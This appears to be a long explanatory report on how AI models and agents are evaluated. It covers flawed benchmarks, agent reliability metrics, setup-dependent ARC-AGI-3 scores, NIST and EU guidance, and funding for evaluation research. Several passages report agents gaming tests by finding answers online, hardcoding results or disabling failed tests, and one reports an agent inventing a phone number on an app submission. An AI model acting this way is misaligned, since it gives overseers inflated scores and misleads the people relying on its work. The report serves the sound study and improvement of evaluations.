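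Weak tests are a common reason for accepting wrong code. Suppose a program should replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. If the tests use only negative numbers, a program that always returns zero will pass. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that tests in SWE-bench Verified missed enough wrong fixes to make 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

They also repaired CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites through known weaknesses. In one such attack, the agent tells the database to pause if a guess about its contents is right, so a delay confirms the guess. The checker only looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by writing the command anywhere, even where it never ran. This flaw overstated performance by 32.5%. Another kind of attack succeeded so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected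 a bug. The agents could reach a forbidden server directly, without going through the website they were supposed to attack, and closing this route lowered their success rates by 10%. Together, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points. An error of that size in a test of hacking ability could cause a false alarm about a model.

Researchers also repaired or replaced other benchmarks. Another team found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks and verified the remaining 26. SWE-bench, ARC-AGI, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and METR's time-horizon test all had successors within about two years, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026). But many benchmarks needed replacing because models were already scoring close to the maximum, so a new version isn't always a response to criticism.

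Some newer benchmarks explicitly follow the critics' advice. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through Zhu and colleagues' checklist and says its main gap is that it has no comparison with human researchers. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers, runs every model in the same plain scaffold and reports the full cost. *ClawProBench* (2026) has a held-out set and runs each scenario three times. It is unclear how typical these three benchmarks are.

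### What the logs revealed

In *AI Agents That Matter*, the Princeton researchers called for a standard way to run agent tests. They then built one with a larger group that included Zhu and Jin. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. Their software, HAL, spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts a test from weeks to hours. Before this, only two of the nine benchmarks had been used to test four or more of these models in the same scaffold.

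The scaffold greatly affected cost and sometimes changed which model looked better. On a web-browsing test, GPT-5 cost $171 in one scaffold and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 in another, though their accuracies differed by two points. Claude models did better in the more expensive scaffold and OpenAI's models in the cheaper one, so ranking models in a single scaffold could favor one company. More reasoning effort failed to raise accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

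Kapoor and colleagues also used a language model to search the agents' logs for shortcuts and errors. In eight cases, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Some used the wrong credit card to book a flight, which would matter far more to a customer than failing to find a flight. On three benchmarks, the agents hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of failed tasks, so some of these failures may not reflect a lack of ability.

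The evaluators also found a mistake in their own work by reading the logs. They had used a scaffold from τ-bench's official code that included real test tasks among its worked examples. The scores alone would have looked normal. The evaluators had already paid for the runs when they found the problem, and they dropped the results.

The researchers checked a sample of the flagged logs by hand. This can reveal false alarms but not shortcuts that the search missed, so the true number of shortcuts may be higher. They published all the logs, about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, so that others could look for more.

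### Two scores for the same model

ARC-AGI-3 is a clear recent example of a test whose scores depend on the setup. Run by the organization ARC Prize, it is a set of small puzzle games without instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize used the same plain setup for every model, and in July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% with it.

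OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the model's low score to the test setup. After every action, the software discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead of deleting parts of it, as it does in ChatGPT. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens. ARC Prize replied that it avoided settings specific to one provider to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

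By September, ARC Prize was testing OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, in two setups. The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarizes long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the scores on games outside the public set.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
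| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, high effort | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At low effort, the change of setup was worth 80 points.

The 99.9% score supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra, using OpenAI's memory features, can learn unfamiliar games of this type and play them at least as efficiently as ARC Prize's human baseline. This is the more relevant score for judging what the model is capable of. The 62.7% score supports comparisons with other models in the same plain setup, where each model has to choose what to write down, but it would be misleading as an estimate of GPT-6 Astra's best performance. Neither score shows how the model would handle open-ended work, since the games have fixed rules and goals.

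Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score shows very little. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticized OpenAI for announcing a new era based on the 99.9% score. ARC Prize had promised to report both scores with clear labels, but its *Results* list gives only one score per model and doesn't name the setups. It puts GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, so a reader could mistake the whole jump for two months of progress in the models. By November, the column also hardly separated the best models, with GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%.

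### Does the agent succeed every time?

An agent that completes 70% of its tasks might always succeed on the same 70%, or it might have a 70% chance on every task. The average score is the same, but a company could avoid giving the predictable agent the tasks it fails. The unpredictable agent has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts at a task, but only a 17% chance of succeeding all five times.

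Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of successful runs on task $t$, then the consistency of an agent's results over $T$ tasks is

$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_t(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

The predictable agent scores 1. The unpredictable one scores $(2\times0.7-1)^2=0.16$ if each task is run many times. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, which would raise its score to about 0.33 on average, because with so few runs, similar results can occur by chance and look like consistency.

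This is one of twelve measures, which they group into four qualities borrowed from safety engineering in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* also covers whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources each time.
- *Robustness* is how well it copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* is whether its stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for tasks it gets right.
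- *Safety* combines how often it breaks set rules with how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score averages the other three qualities and leaves safety out, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, the set of 165 assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much more. Most models handled technical faults well, but many still did worse when the same instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The newest models broke fewer rules and estimated their own chances of success more accurately. Their most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

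For τ-bench, the team used only the 26 verified tasks. Agents scored higher on these than on the full set, and nearly all of them looked more predictable. A wrong answer key makes a confident, correct agent appear overconfident, so faults in a benchmark can distort measures of reliability as well as accuracy.

The study supports the claim that higher accuracy doesn't guarantee reliability, but it is too narrow to show how reliable agents are in general. It covers two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and 26 tasks is a small sample. A language model judged the safety violations. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of measures is partly subjective, and another set could give a different trend. The survey *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends the list for agents that act on the outside world to include whether they can recover from errors and whether people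 can control them.

In March 2026, the Princeton team drew on earlier results from 14 models to comment on the US government's draft guidance for automated benchmarks. The draft, published by NIST, treated the number of trials per question mainly as a tradeoff between cost and uncertainty. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to recommend tests with reworded prompts and deliberate faults. It also said that safety evaluations of agents can't be meaningful without published transcripts. It recommended that evaluators state whether a person will check the agent's work, because 90% accuracy may be good enough for an assistant but far too low for an agent that acts alone.

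### One real task, watched closely

Even after a benchmark is repaired, scores may rise faster than usefulness, because developers can train on tasks that a program can set and grade hundreds of times. Automated benchmarks can also understate what agents can do, because nobody will spend $20,000 on each of several hundred tasks or help an agent past every broken login page. *AI Agents That Matter*, the Princeton paper, cited a study in which simple human feedback raised GPT-4's success on hard programming problems from 0% to over 86%.

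In *Open-World Evaluations*, Kapoor and colleagues, now including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, propose complementing benchmarks with tests that give an agent one or a few long, real tasks. People can step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators study the logs in detail. Anthropic had already tried something similar by having Claude agents write a C compiler, which cost about $20,000.

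For their own trial, Kapoor and colleagues had an agent build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through the review. It succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. The trial cost about $1,000. Development cost $25, and nearly all the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had finished its review. The logs also showed that the agent invented a phone number for the application. The researchers told Apple about the results four weeks before publishing them, because agents might soon submit spam apps in large numbers.

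The trial revealed the invented phone number and the wasted money, which a pass rate on coding problems would have missed. But researchers can't use a single success to rank models or estimate how often an agent would succeed again. Other teams can't repeat the trial exactly, because websites change and the agent may find accounts of earlier attempts online. Help from people can also make an agent look more independent than it was.

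Kapoor and colleagues accept these limits. To reduce them, they recommend that evaluators state what they are trying to measure, do a dry run, monitor the agent as it works, record every intervention, report the cost and release the logs. They also recommend that evaluators who can afford it report success rates for a given budget or number of attempts, which would help distinguish an agent that can usually publish an app from one that did it once.

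## What have governments and standards bodies asked for?

In 2023, governments mostly asked AI companies to test their models. By 2026, public bodies were also telling evaluators how to run the tests. The US standards agency NIST, the European Commission, and a network of institutes from nine countries and the EU have published guidance, though only the Commission's is backed by a binding law. Much of the guidance resembles what Apollo Research and the academic critics had asked for.

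### New names for the institutes

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told the center to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies now have to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in official communications, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The center's name changed again as a result, and by late October it was called CAISSI, the name used in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). "SI" in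 the title of a recent US document has the same meaning as "AI" in older ones.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in November 2024, is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the Network has refocused on the science behind evaluations. In NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US government's CAISI said it also takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence".

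### NIST's draft on automated benchmarks

On 30 January 2026, CAISI published a draft of *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, also known as NIST AI 800-2. It covers benchmarks in which a program or another model, rather than a person, scores each answer. The draft is voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI wrote that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Apollo had said much the same two years earlier.

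NIST's draft best practices cover three stages of an evaluation, starting with its purpose. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, evaluators should write down how they will use the result and which ability they want to measure. For each benchmark, they should also record whether it measures that ability directly or is only a proxy. For instance, a company that wants a coding assistant for its own software would have to record SWE-bench Verified as a proxy, because its tasks come from other people's projects. NIST thinks automated benchmarks work best for structured tasks that stay the same over time and have answers a program can verify. They are less suitable when quality is subjective or when a person works alongside the model.

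The next stage is running the test, for which NIST names four design principles: comparability between models, external validity, cost control and "performance optimization", its term for elicitation. These can conflict. For example, tuning a prompt to one model may bring out its best performance but make the comparison with other models less fair, and more reasoning effort usually raises both the score and the cost. NIST treats internet access as an especially important decision, because a model that can search the web may find the answers online.

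The last stage is analysis and reporting. NIST says evaluators should give a confidence interval or standard error and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. It distinguishes variation between a model's answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions, as Miller's formulas do, and warns that this analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and test conditions. A companion report, AI 800-3, covers the statistics in more detail. NIST also suggests publishing results for individual questions as well as averages, and describes releasing full transcripts as an emerging practice.

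### What the comments asked for

NIST accepted comments until 31 March 2026 but didn't plan to publish them, so the ones that are easy to find come from groups that posted their own.

The Princeton researchers who had asked for repeated runs also wanted reliability to be a goal of evaluation in its own right. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*, they pointed out that NIST's framework for managing AI risks already makes "valid and reliable" the foundation of trustworthy AI. In that framework, a reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. The researchers also asked NIST to have evaluators compare a model's stated confidence with its success rate and report how severe its failures were.

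Another group, The Box Commons, was more concerned with who reads the results. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), it noted that certifiers, regulators and insurers increasingly rely on evaluations and asked NIST to take account of readers without technical training.

The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) used the draft guidance to test whether several language models showed racial bias when recommending houses, including by steering buyers toward or away from neighborhoods because of their race. In its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), which 17 other organizations also signed, NFHA concluded that the most important decisions come in the first stage. If nobody sets out to measure discrimination, evaluators can carry out every later step well and still miss it.

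The coalition asked NIST to:

- include tests for *disparate treatment*, where a model gives different outputs for identical inputs depending on a person's race or another protected characteristic, and for *disparate impact*, where the outcomes are worse for one group
- set higher standards for fields such as housing, lending, employment and health care, including results broken down by group and monitoring after release
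- support public benchmarks for these fields that look for patterns such as steering
- recommend what to do when an evaluation finds harm or shows that a system is unfit for its purpose.

The last request is close to Richard Ngo's complaint that many proposed safety tests wouldn't lead to any useful response.

In NFHA's trial, staff checked the raw data by hand and found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. The evaluation also depended on a judge model that its provider could withdraw at any time, which would make the test impossible to repeat in the same form. The letter gives no figures on how the tested models behaved, so it is better evidence of gaps in the guidance than of bias in the models. The coalition also wants NIST to "require" certain tests, but NIST can only recommend them because the draft is a voluntary document.

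NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version as of early December 2026. The International Network's July guidance still refers to the draft, and NIST's list of news from the center doesn't include a final version, though this is weak evidence because the list omits the draft too.

### What the International Network agrees on

CAISI hosted the Network's members in San Diego in December 2025, together with people from industry and other technical organizations. In February 2026, the Network published eight points of agreement:

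1. Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they develop or run it.
2. They should describe their methods and reasons well enough for others to repeat the work.
3. They should decide whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in expected use, and set up the test to match.
4. They should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
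5. They should describe each evaluation separately, including how they elicited the model's abilities.
6. They should make the main findings understandable to non-specialists.
7. They should give uncertainty estimates and make test conditions realistic.
8. They should consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may not work equally well everywhere.

The third point allows both approaches in the disagreement between METR and the academic critics. An evaluator may test for the worst case or for ordinary use, but has to say which. The rest of the list is quite general. Agreeing that evaluators should report uncertainty is much easier than agreeing on how much uncertainty is acceptable when a company wants to release a model.

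The members and industry representatives also listed five questions they had not settled. One was whether every evaluation needs a *risk model*, a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. Some evaluators use risk models to focus their tests on concrete scenarios, but attendees pointed out that not every evaluation tries to measure risk. The other questions were what to prioritize with limited resources, what to keep secret, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

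By July, three member institutes had published their own answers, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). France's institute recommended first identifying who will make a decision based on the evaluation and which results would change what they do. Evaluators can then start with light tests and go deeper only if the light tests reveal something. Singapore's institute described how to test whole systems in realistic environments, measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency, with exceptions for dangerous details.

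### The Network's instructions for elicitation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished its first best-practice document in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run automated tests that others have developed. It builds on NIST's draft but gives more detailed advice on elicitation.

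The main rule is to tune the set-up on different questions from the ones used for the final score. Otherwise, evaluators may choose a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions, and the score will be too high. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends a three-way split:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | A few questions, such as 2 to 5 | Trying the model by hand and seeing how it behaves |
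| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Improving prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | The final score only |

Evaluators should not look at the evaluation set while they are tuning. They should record every change, including settings they tried and dropped, along with the reason for it and its effect.

This protects against an inflated score but makes the score less precise. If a model scores 70% on a test of 200 questions, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points. If evaluators keep only 50 for the final score, the standard error doubles to 6.5 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 57% to 83%. The Network says its percentages are only a rule of thumb, since a very large test doesn't need to use most of its questions for tuning. With small tests of expert knowledge, though, evaluators may have to choose between using enough questions to elicit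 the model's abilities well and keeping enough to score it precisely.

The document also addresses whether to use the same prompts for every model or tailor them, a problem Anthropic raised in 2023. The Network says that scoring should always be the same for every model, but that whether prompts and settings should be the same depends on the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know what a model can do should adapt them to the model, because a poorly suited prompt reveals little about its abilities. ARC Prize's two scores for GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this advice, as long as readers can tell them apart.

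Some of the Network's advice concerns settings that evaluators could easily overlook. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make a model's answers fully repeatable, partly because of how providers batch requests. The same model can also perform differently depending on which company runs it, since one provider may compress the model to save money or limit how much text it can read at once. The Network therefore wants evaluators to record the provider as well as the model's version.

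### Finding out why a result is wrong

The Network recommends starting with small runs and moving to the full test only once those work properly. It also advises evaluators to read transcripts, especially of failures and odd results, and to sort the failures by type. If there are too many transcripts to read, a language model can search them, but people should check a sample of its findings.

| Problem | Suggested response |
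|---|---|
| The model cheats, for example by finding answers online or disabling a test it has failed | Cut off internet access unless it is essential, isolate the test environment, and scan the transcripts |
| The model shows that it knows it is being tested | Report this with the results and discuss how it affects their validity |
| The model misreads instructions, makes formatting errors or subtly refuses | Look for these failures in the transcripts and adjust the procedure |
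| The provider is running a degraded version of the model | Compare results on the exploratory set with published scores |

The Network offers a rule for reporting evaluation awareness but no solution to it. It acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without saying so, and that measuring this is still a research problem. A transcript with no mention of testing is therefore weak evidence that the model behaved as it would in real use.

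The suggested check for a degraded model is also weak if the exploratory set has only five questions. A healthy model that normally gets 80% right would get three or fewer of the five right about 26% of the time. A degraded model that gets 60% right would get at least four right about a third of the time. The check would catch a badly broken set-up, but evaluators need a larger sample to detect a moderate loss of ability.

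The document leaves out six kinds of evaluation:

- attempts to get around a model's safeguards
- tests of agents
- assessments that need experts in a specialized field
- propensity tests
- human uplift studies
- open-world evaluations, such as the trial in which an agent published an iPhone app.

It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. Many of the tests that matter most for safety are therefore outside its scope. A new evaluator could use it to give a model a chemistry exam properly, but not to find out whether the model helps a novice make a weapon.

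For some of these areas, the Network recommends other work: METR's example protocol, Zhu and colleagues' checklist and Rabanser and colleagues' reliability measures for agents, and Kapoor and colleagues' paper for open-world evaluations. These recommendations are direct evidence that the calls reached the people who write official guidance, although a suggestion for further reading is much weaker than a requirement. The Network plans to write more guidance, particularly on agents.

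### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024), fellows at RAND, noted that the EU was then the only jurisdiction with such a mandate, and that no standards existed to ensure the evaluations were any good.

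The European Commission published the final text of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* on 10 July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting of its safety and security chapter. Appendix 3 requires evaluations to have external validity, reproducibility and *internal validity*, which means that a result is correct under the conditions of the test itself. The airline test in τ-bench lacked internal validity because it gave credit to an agent that did nothing.

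According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the appendix also requires companies that sign the Code to use elicitation methods that are at least "state-of-the-art" and that match both the resources of people who might misuse the model and the way the company expects customers to use it. A test with a small computing budget would be inadequate if likely attackers had a larger one. Signatories must also try to keep the model from deceiving its testers.

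Unlike the NIST draft and the Network's document, the Code requires its signatories to arrange outside testing. They must have qualified independent evaluators assess the model unless it is already proven comparably safe to another model, or they can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The strength of this duty in practice depends on what counts as reasonable effort. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's internal activations, its chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025)).

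Signatories also commit to lighter tests at set points throughout a model's life, which don't have to meet the standards in Appendix 3. At a minimum, they have to complete a full risk assessment before they put the model on the market.

A company with a model in this category must comply with the AI Act, but it can decline to sign the Code and show its compliance another way. The Act's duties for these models took effect on 2 August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them, for example by demanding access to a model or ordering a recall, were due to begin a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). CSET suggested that the Code's safety chapter might also influence what other countries expect of AI developers.

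In a statement that accompanies the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs doubted whether the EU was ready to apply the chapter. They had written it for about 5 to 15 companies, but the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. They wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and asked for regular updates to the Code, for example every two years. They cited the UK AI Security Institute as an example to follow because it had hired experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, even though it has no regulation to enforce.

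Staff matter a great deal because Appendix 3 relies on judgment. The standard for "state-of-the-art" elicitation changes whenever someone finds a better method, and an official who can't run an evaluation will struggle to tell whether a company's elicitation was good enough.

### How RAND's suggestions fit the Code

Two months before the final Code, RAND published *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), a list of possible practices for evaluating general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. It has the same three aims as Appendix 3 and is written partly for companies with duties under the AI Act. The suggestions draw on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields. They cover benchmarks, human uplift studies and practices that apply to many kinds of test.

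RAND arranges the suggestions by stage: design, implementation, execution and documentation. A company preparing its case for the EU could use them to record what it did at each stage to make the result valid and repeatable. This would be especially helpful for uplift studies, for which the Network also refers readers to RAND. But RAND says only that the practices "may promote" the three qualities, so following all of them wouldn't prove compliance.

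Appendix 3 of the Code contains all but portability of the four criteria that Paskov and colleagues proposed in 2024. The overlap may reflect RAND's influence, but the other three criteria, internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, are standard terms in the social sciences, so the drafters could have arrived at them independently.

### Custom tests and uplift studies

NIST has since published drafts on evaluations that AI 800-2 doesn't cover. The first, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, August 2026), is for organizations that want to assess an AI system for their own purposes. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation", and the assessment consists of several "Events", like a decathlon. The Events and a set of "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure.

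Corporate Compliance Insights lists the framework's four stages as articulate and organize, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesize and interrogate. For example, a hospital considering an AI system that writes up doctors' notes might start with the goal of saving time without adding errors. It would then define what counts as an error. It could test the system on recorded consultations and in a trial on one ward, and finally ask whether the combined results justify buying it.

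This is close to what the academic critics wanted. Wallach and colleagues asked evaluators to define a concept before choosing an instrument, and Weidinger and colleagues asked for tests built around particular uses. Because the framework is flexible, two hospitals may design assessments too different for their results to be compared, and a vendor could choose events that its product is likely to pass. Corporate Compliance Insights warns against treating the framework as something to pass, since its purpose is to help an organization learn what it needs to know about a system in its intended use.

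The draft was open for comments until 6 October. NIST has also outlined a proposed standard for AI testing, in which it acknowledges that some qualities can be tested in theory but are not feasible to test in practice.

On 24 November 2026, the center, by then called CAISSI, released SP 2400-801, a draft on human uplift studies. The draft is open for comments until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). CAISI had said in January that it expected to write voluntary guidelines for more kinds of evaluation. Uplift studies were a sensible choice because the Network had left them out.

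### Which rules are binding, and which gaps they share

| Document | Status in early December 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for the most advanced models in effect since August 2025 | Binding |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Final, July 2025 | An optional way to comply with the AI Act |
| NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks | Draft, January 2026 | Voluntary |
| NIST AI 200-2, on custom assessments | Draft, August 2026 | Voluntary |
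| NIST SP 2400-801, on uplift studies | Draft, November 2026 | Voluntary |
| International Network's *Best Practice* | Final, July 2026 | Voluntary |
| RAND's suggestions | Published May 2025 | Advice from a research organization |

None of the US federal documents in the table is binding, though some states have passed laws. Suppliers would still have a strong reason to follow the practices in AI 800-2 if large customers required them in purchasing contracts. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to support AI evaluation when the federal government buys AI systems for one of its programs.

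NIST's benchmark draft, the Network's document and Appendix 3 all address poor external validity, poor reproducibility and weak elicitation. NIST and the Network also ask for uncertainty estimates and a clear statement of what a test is supposed to measure. Apollo Research, METR and the academic critics had raised all these points before the official documents appeared.

The documents differ most on independence. The Network advises outside evaluators but can't get them access to a model, while the Code requires its signatories to give them access, with exceptions. Even the Code leaves each company to propose and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable. METR had left most of its danger thresholds unspecified, and the official guidance on running evaluations hasn't specified them either.

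## Who paid for evaluation research outside the AI companies?

When Apollo Research asked for grants in January 2024, two funding programs for evaluations already existed. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, members of the industry body Frontier Model Forum, announced a $10 million AI Safety Fund, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). A month later, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for benchmarks that test AI agents. More programs followed in 2024 and 2025.

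| Program | Amount | What it asked for | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (2023) | Over $10 million, with over $5 million in the second round | New ways to evaluate capabilities and risks; later also biosecurity, cybersecurity, agents and synthetic content | First-round rules allowed research only on models already in use |
| Open Philanthropy, agent benchmarks (2023) | $25 million, in grants of roughly $0.3–3 million | Difficult, realistic tasks for agents | No question-and-answer tests; no tests of bias, values or refusals |
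| UK systemic safety grants (2024) | £8.5 million, up to £200,000 each | Research on protecting society from AI risks | Evaluations are only one part of the field |
| Anthropic's initiative (2024) | No total announced | Tests of dangerous and advanced capabilities, and tools for building tests | Priority for the danger levels in Anthropic's own policy |
| UK bounty (2024–25) | £3,000–15,000 per successful task | Tests of agents that act alone, and scaffolds | No other kinds of risk |
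| Open Philanthropy, capability evaluations (2025) | $200,000–5 million per grant | Harder benchmarks, research on methods, better access for outside testers | New benchmarks had to test agents and relate to catastrophic risks |
| UK Challenge Fund (2025) | £5 million, up to £200,000 each | Research on AI security and safety | Four areas, none of them evaluation |

The UK's AI Security Institute bought tests most directly through its bounty, which offered £100 to £200 per hour of development time, plus £2,000 for computing costs to applicants who reached the second stage. It wanted scaffolds as well as tasks so that it wouldn't underestimate a model's abilities. The systemic safety grants had a broader purpose. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding* gave deepfakes and cyberattacks as examples of risks researchers might study. The later Challenge Fund covers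 safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience, according to My Research Connect's *AISI Challenge Fund*, though a project in any of these areas could include some testing.

Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization with its own safety science program, also gave money to the AI Safety Fund and METR. In December 2025 it funded a pilot for a set of unsolved mathematics problems by Epoch AI, the research group that publishes an index of model ability.

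### What $25 million bought

Open Philanthropy wanted its 2023 call to help settle a disagreement about the effects of AI agents. Some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at nearly everything within five to twenty years, while others expected modest effects, and existing benchmarks couldn't show who was right. A good new benchmark would give skeptics reason to worry more if agents did well on it, and worried experts reason to worry a little less if agents did badly.

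The call prioritized three qualities. Tasks should have construct validity, which in practice meant coming from real jobs. The hardest tasks should matter a great deal and take a human expert at least a few hours. Scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for example through partial credit. In a phishing task, an evaluator could separately score the agent's research on the target, its email and its copy of a login page.

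To get these qualities, Open Philanthropy was willing to give up low cost, objective scoring and exact reproducibility, and to accept a benchmark with only 10 or 20 tasks. That is a reasonable trade for an early warning, but it conflicts with what the statisticians wanted. If an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 30% to 70%. Such a test could detect a jump from 10% to 80%, but it couldn't separate two similar agents. Partial credit helps somewhat. If it reduced the standard deviation of the task scores from 0.5 to 0.3, the standard error on 20 tasks would fall from about 11 percentage points to 7.

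One grant of $547,452 went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of web-based tasks that software engineers, managers and accountants do at work, according to Open Philanthropy. Another, of $1,045,620, went to Princeton University for a software-engineering benchmark. At least two of the professors who received grants were also developing agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the objection that better benchmarks might speed up the development of dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed this risk.

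The best-documented results are LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research, and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The UK and US institutes used both to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. That is a success for a research grant, since many academic benchmarks are never used in decisions about a particular model.

Coefficient Giving soon found both LAB-Bench and Cybench too limited. By early 2025, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet had matched or beaten people in two of LAB-Bench's five categories. Cybench doesn't directly test whether a model can find the kind of unknown software weakness that elite hackers exploit. In its 2025 call, *Capability evaluations are not on track*, the funder asked for tests strong enough to "rule in" a risk, meaning a high score would be convincing evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

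Anthropic had run into the same difficulty. It admitted in *A new initiative for developing third-party model evaluations* that when models did very well on a safety test, experts usually concluded that the result wasn't enough to worry them. A funder can therefore pay for a difficult, well-built test and still not learn whether the model is dangerous.

### New tests or research on methods?

Apollo mainly wanted research on methods, but the public grant records contain far more money for new tests.

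All $25 million from the 2023 call went to benchmark projects, because applicants had to create a benchmark to be eligible. A companion call for other research on the effects of language models closed after $2 million in grants, part of which paid for a panel of expert forecasters. The UK bounty also paid for new tasks and scaffolds.

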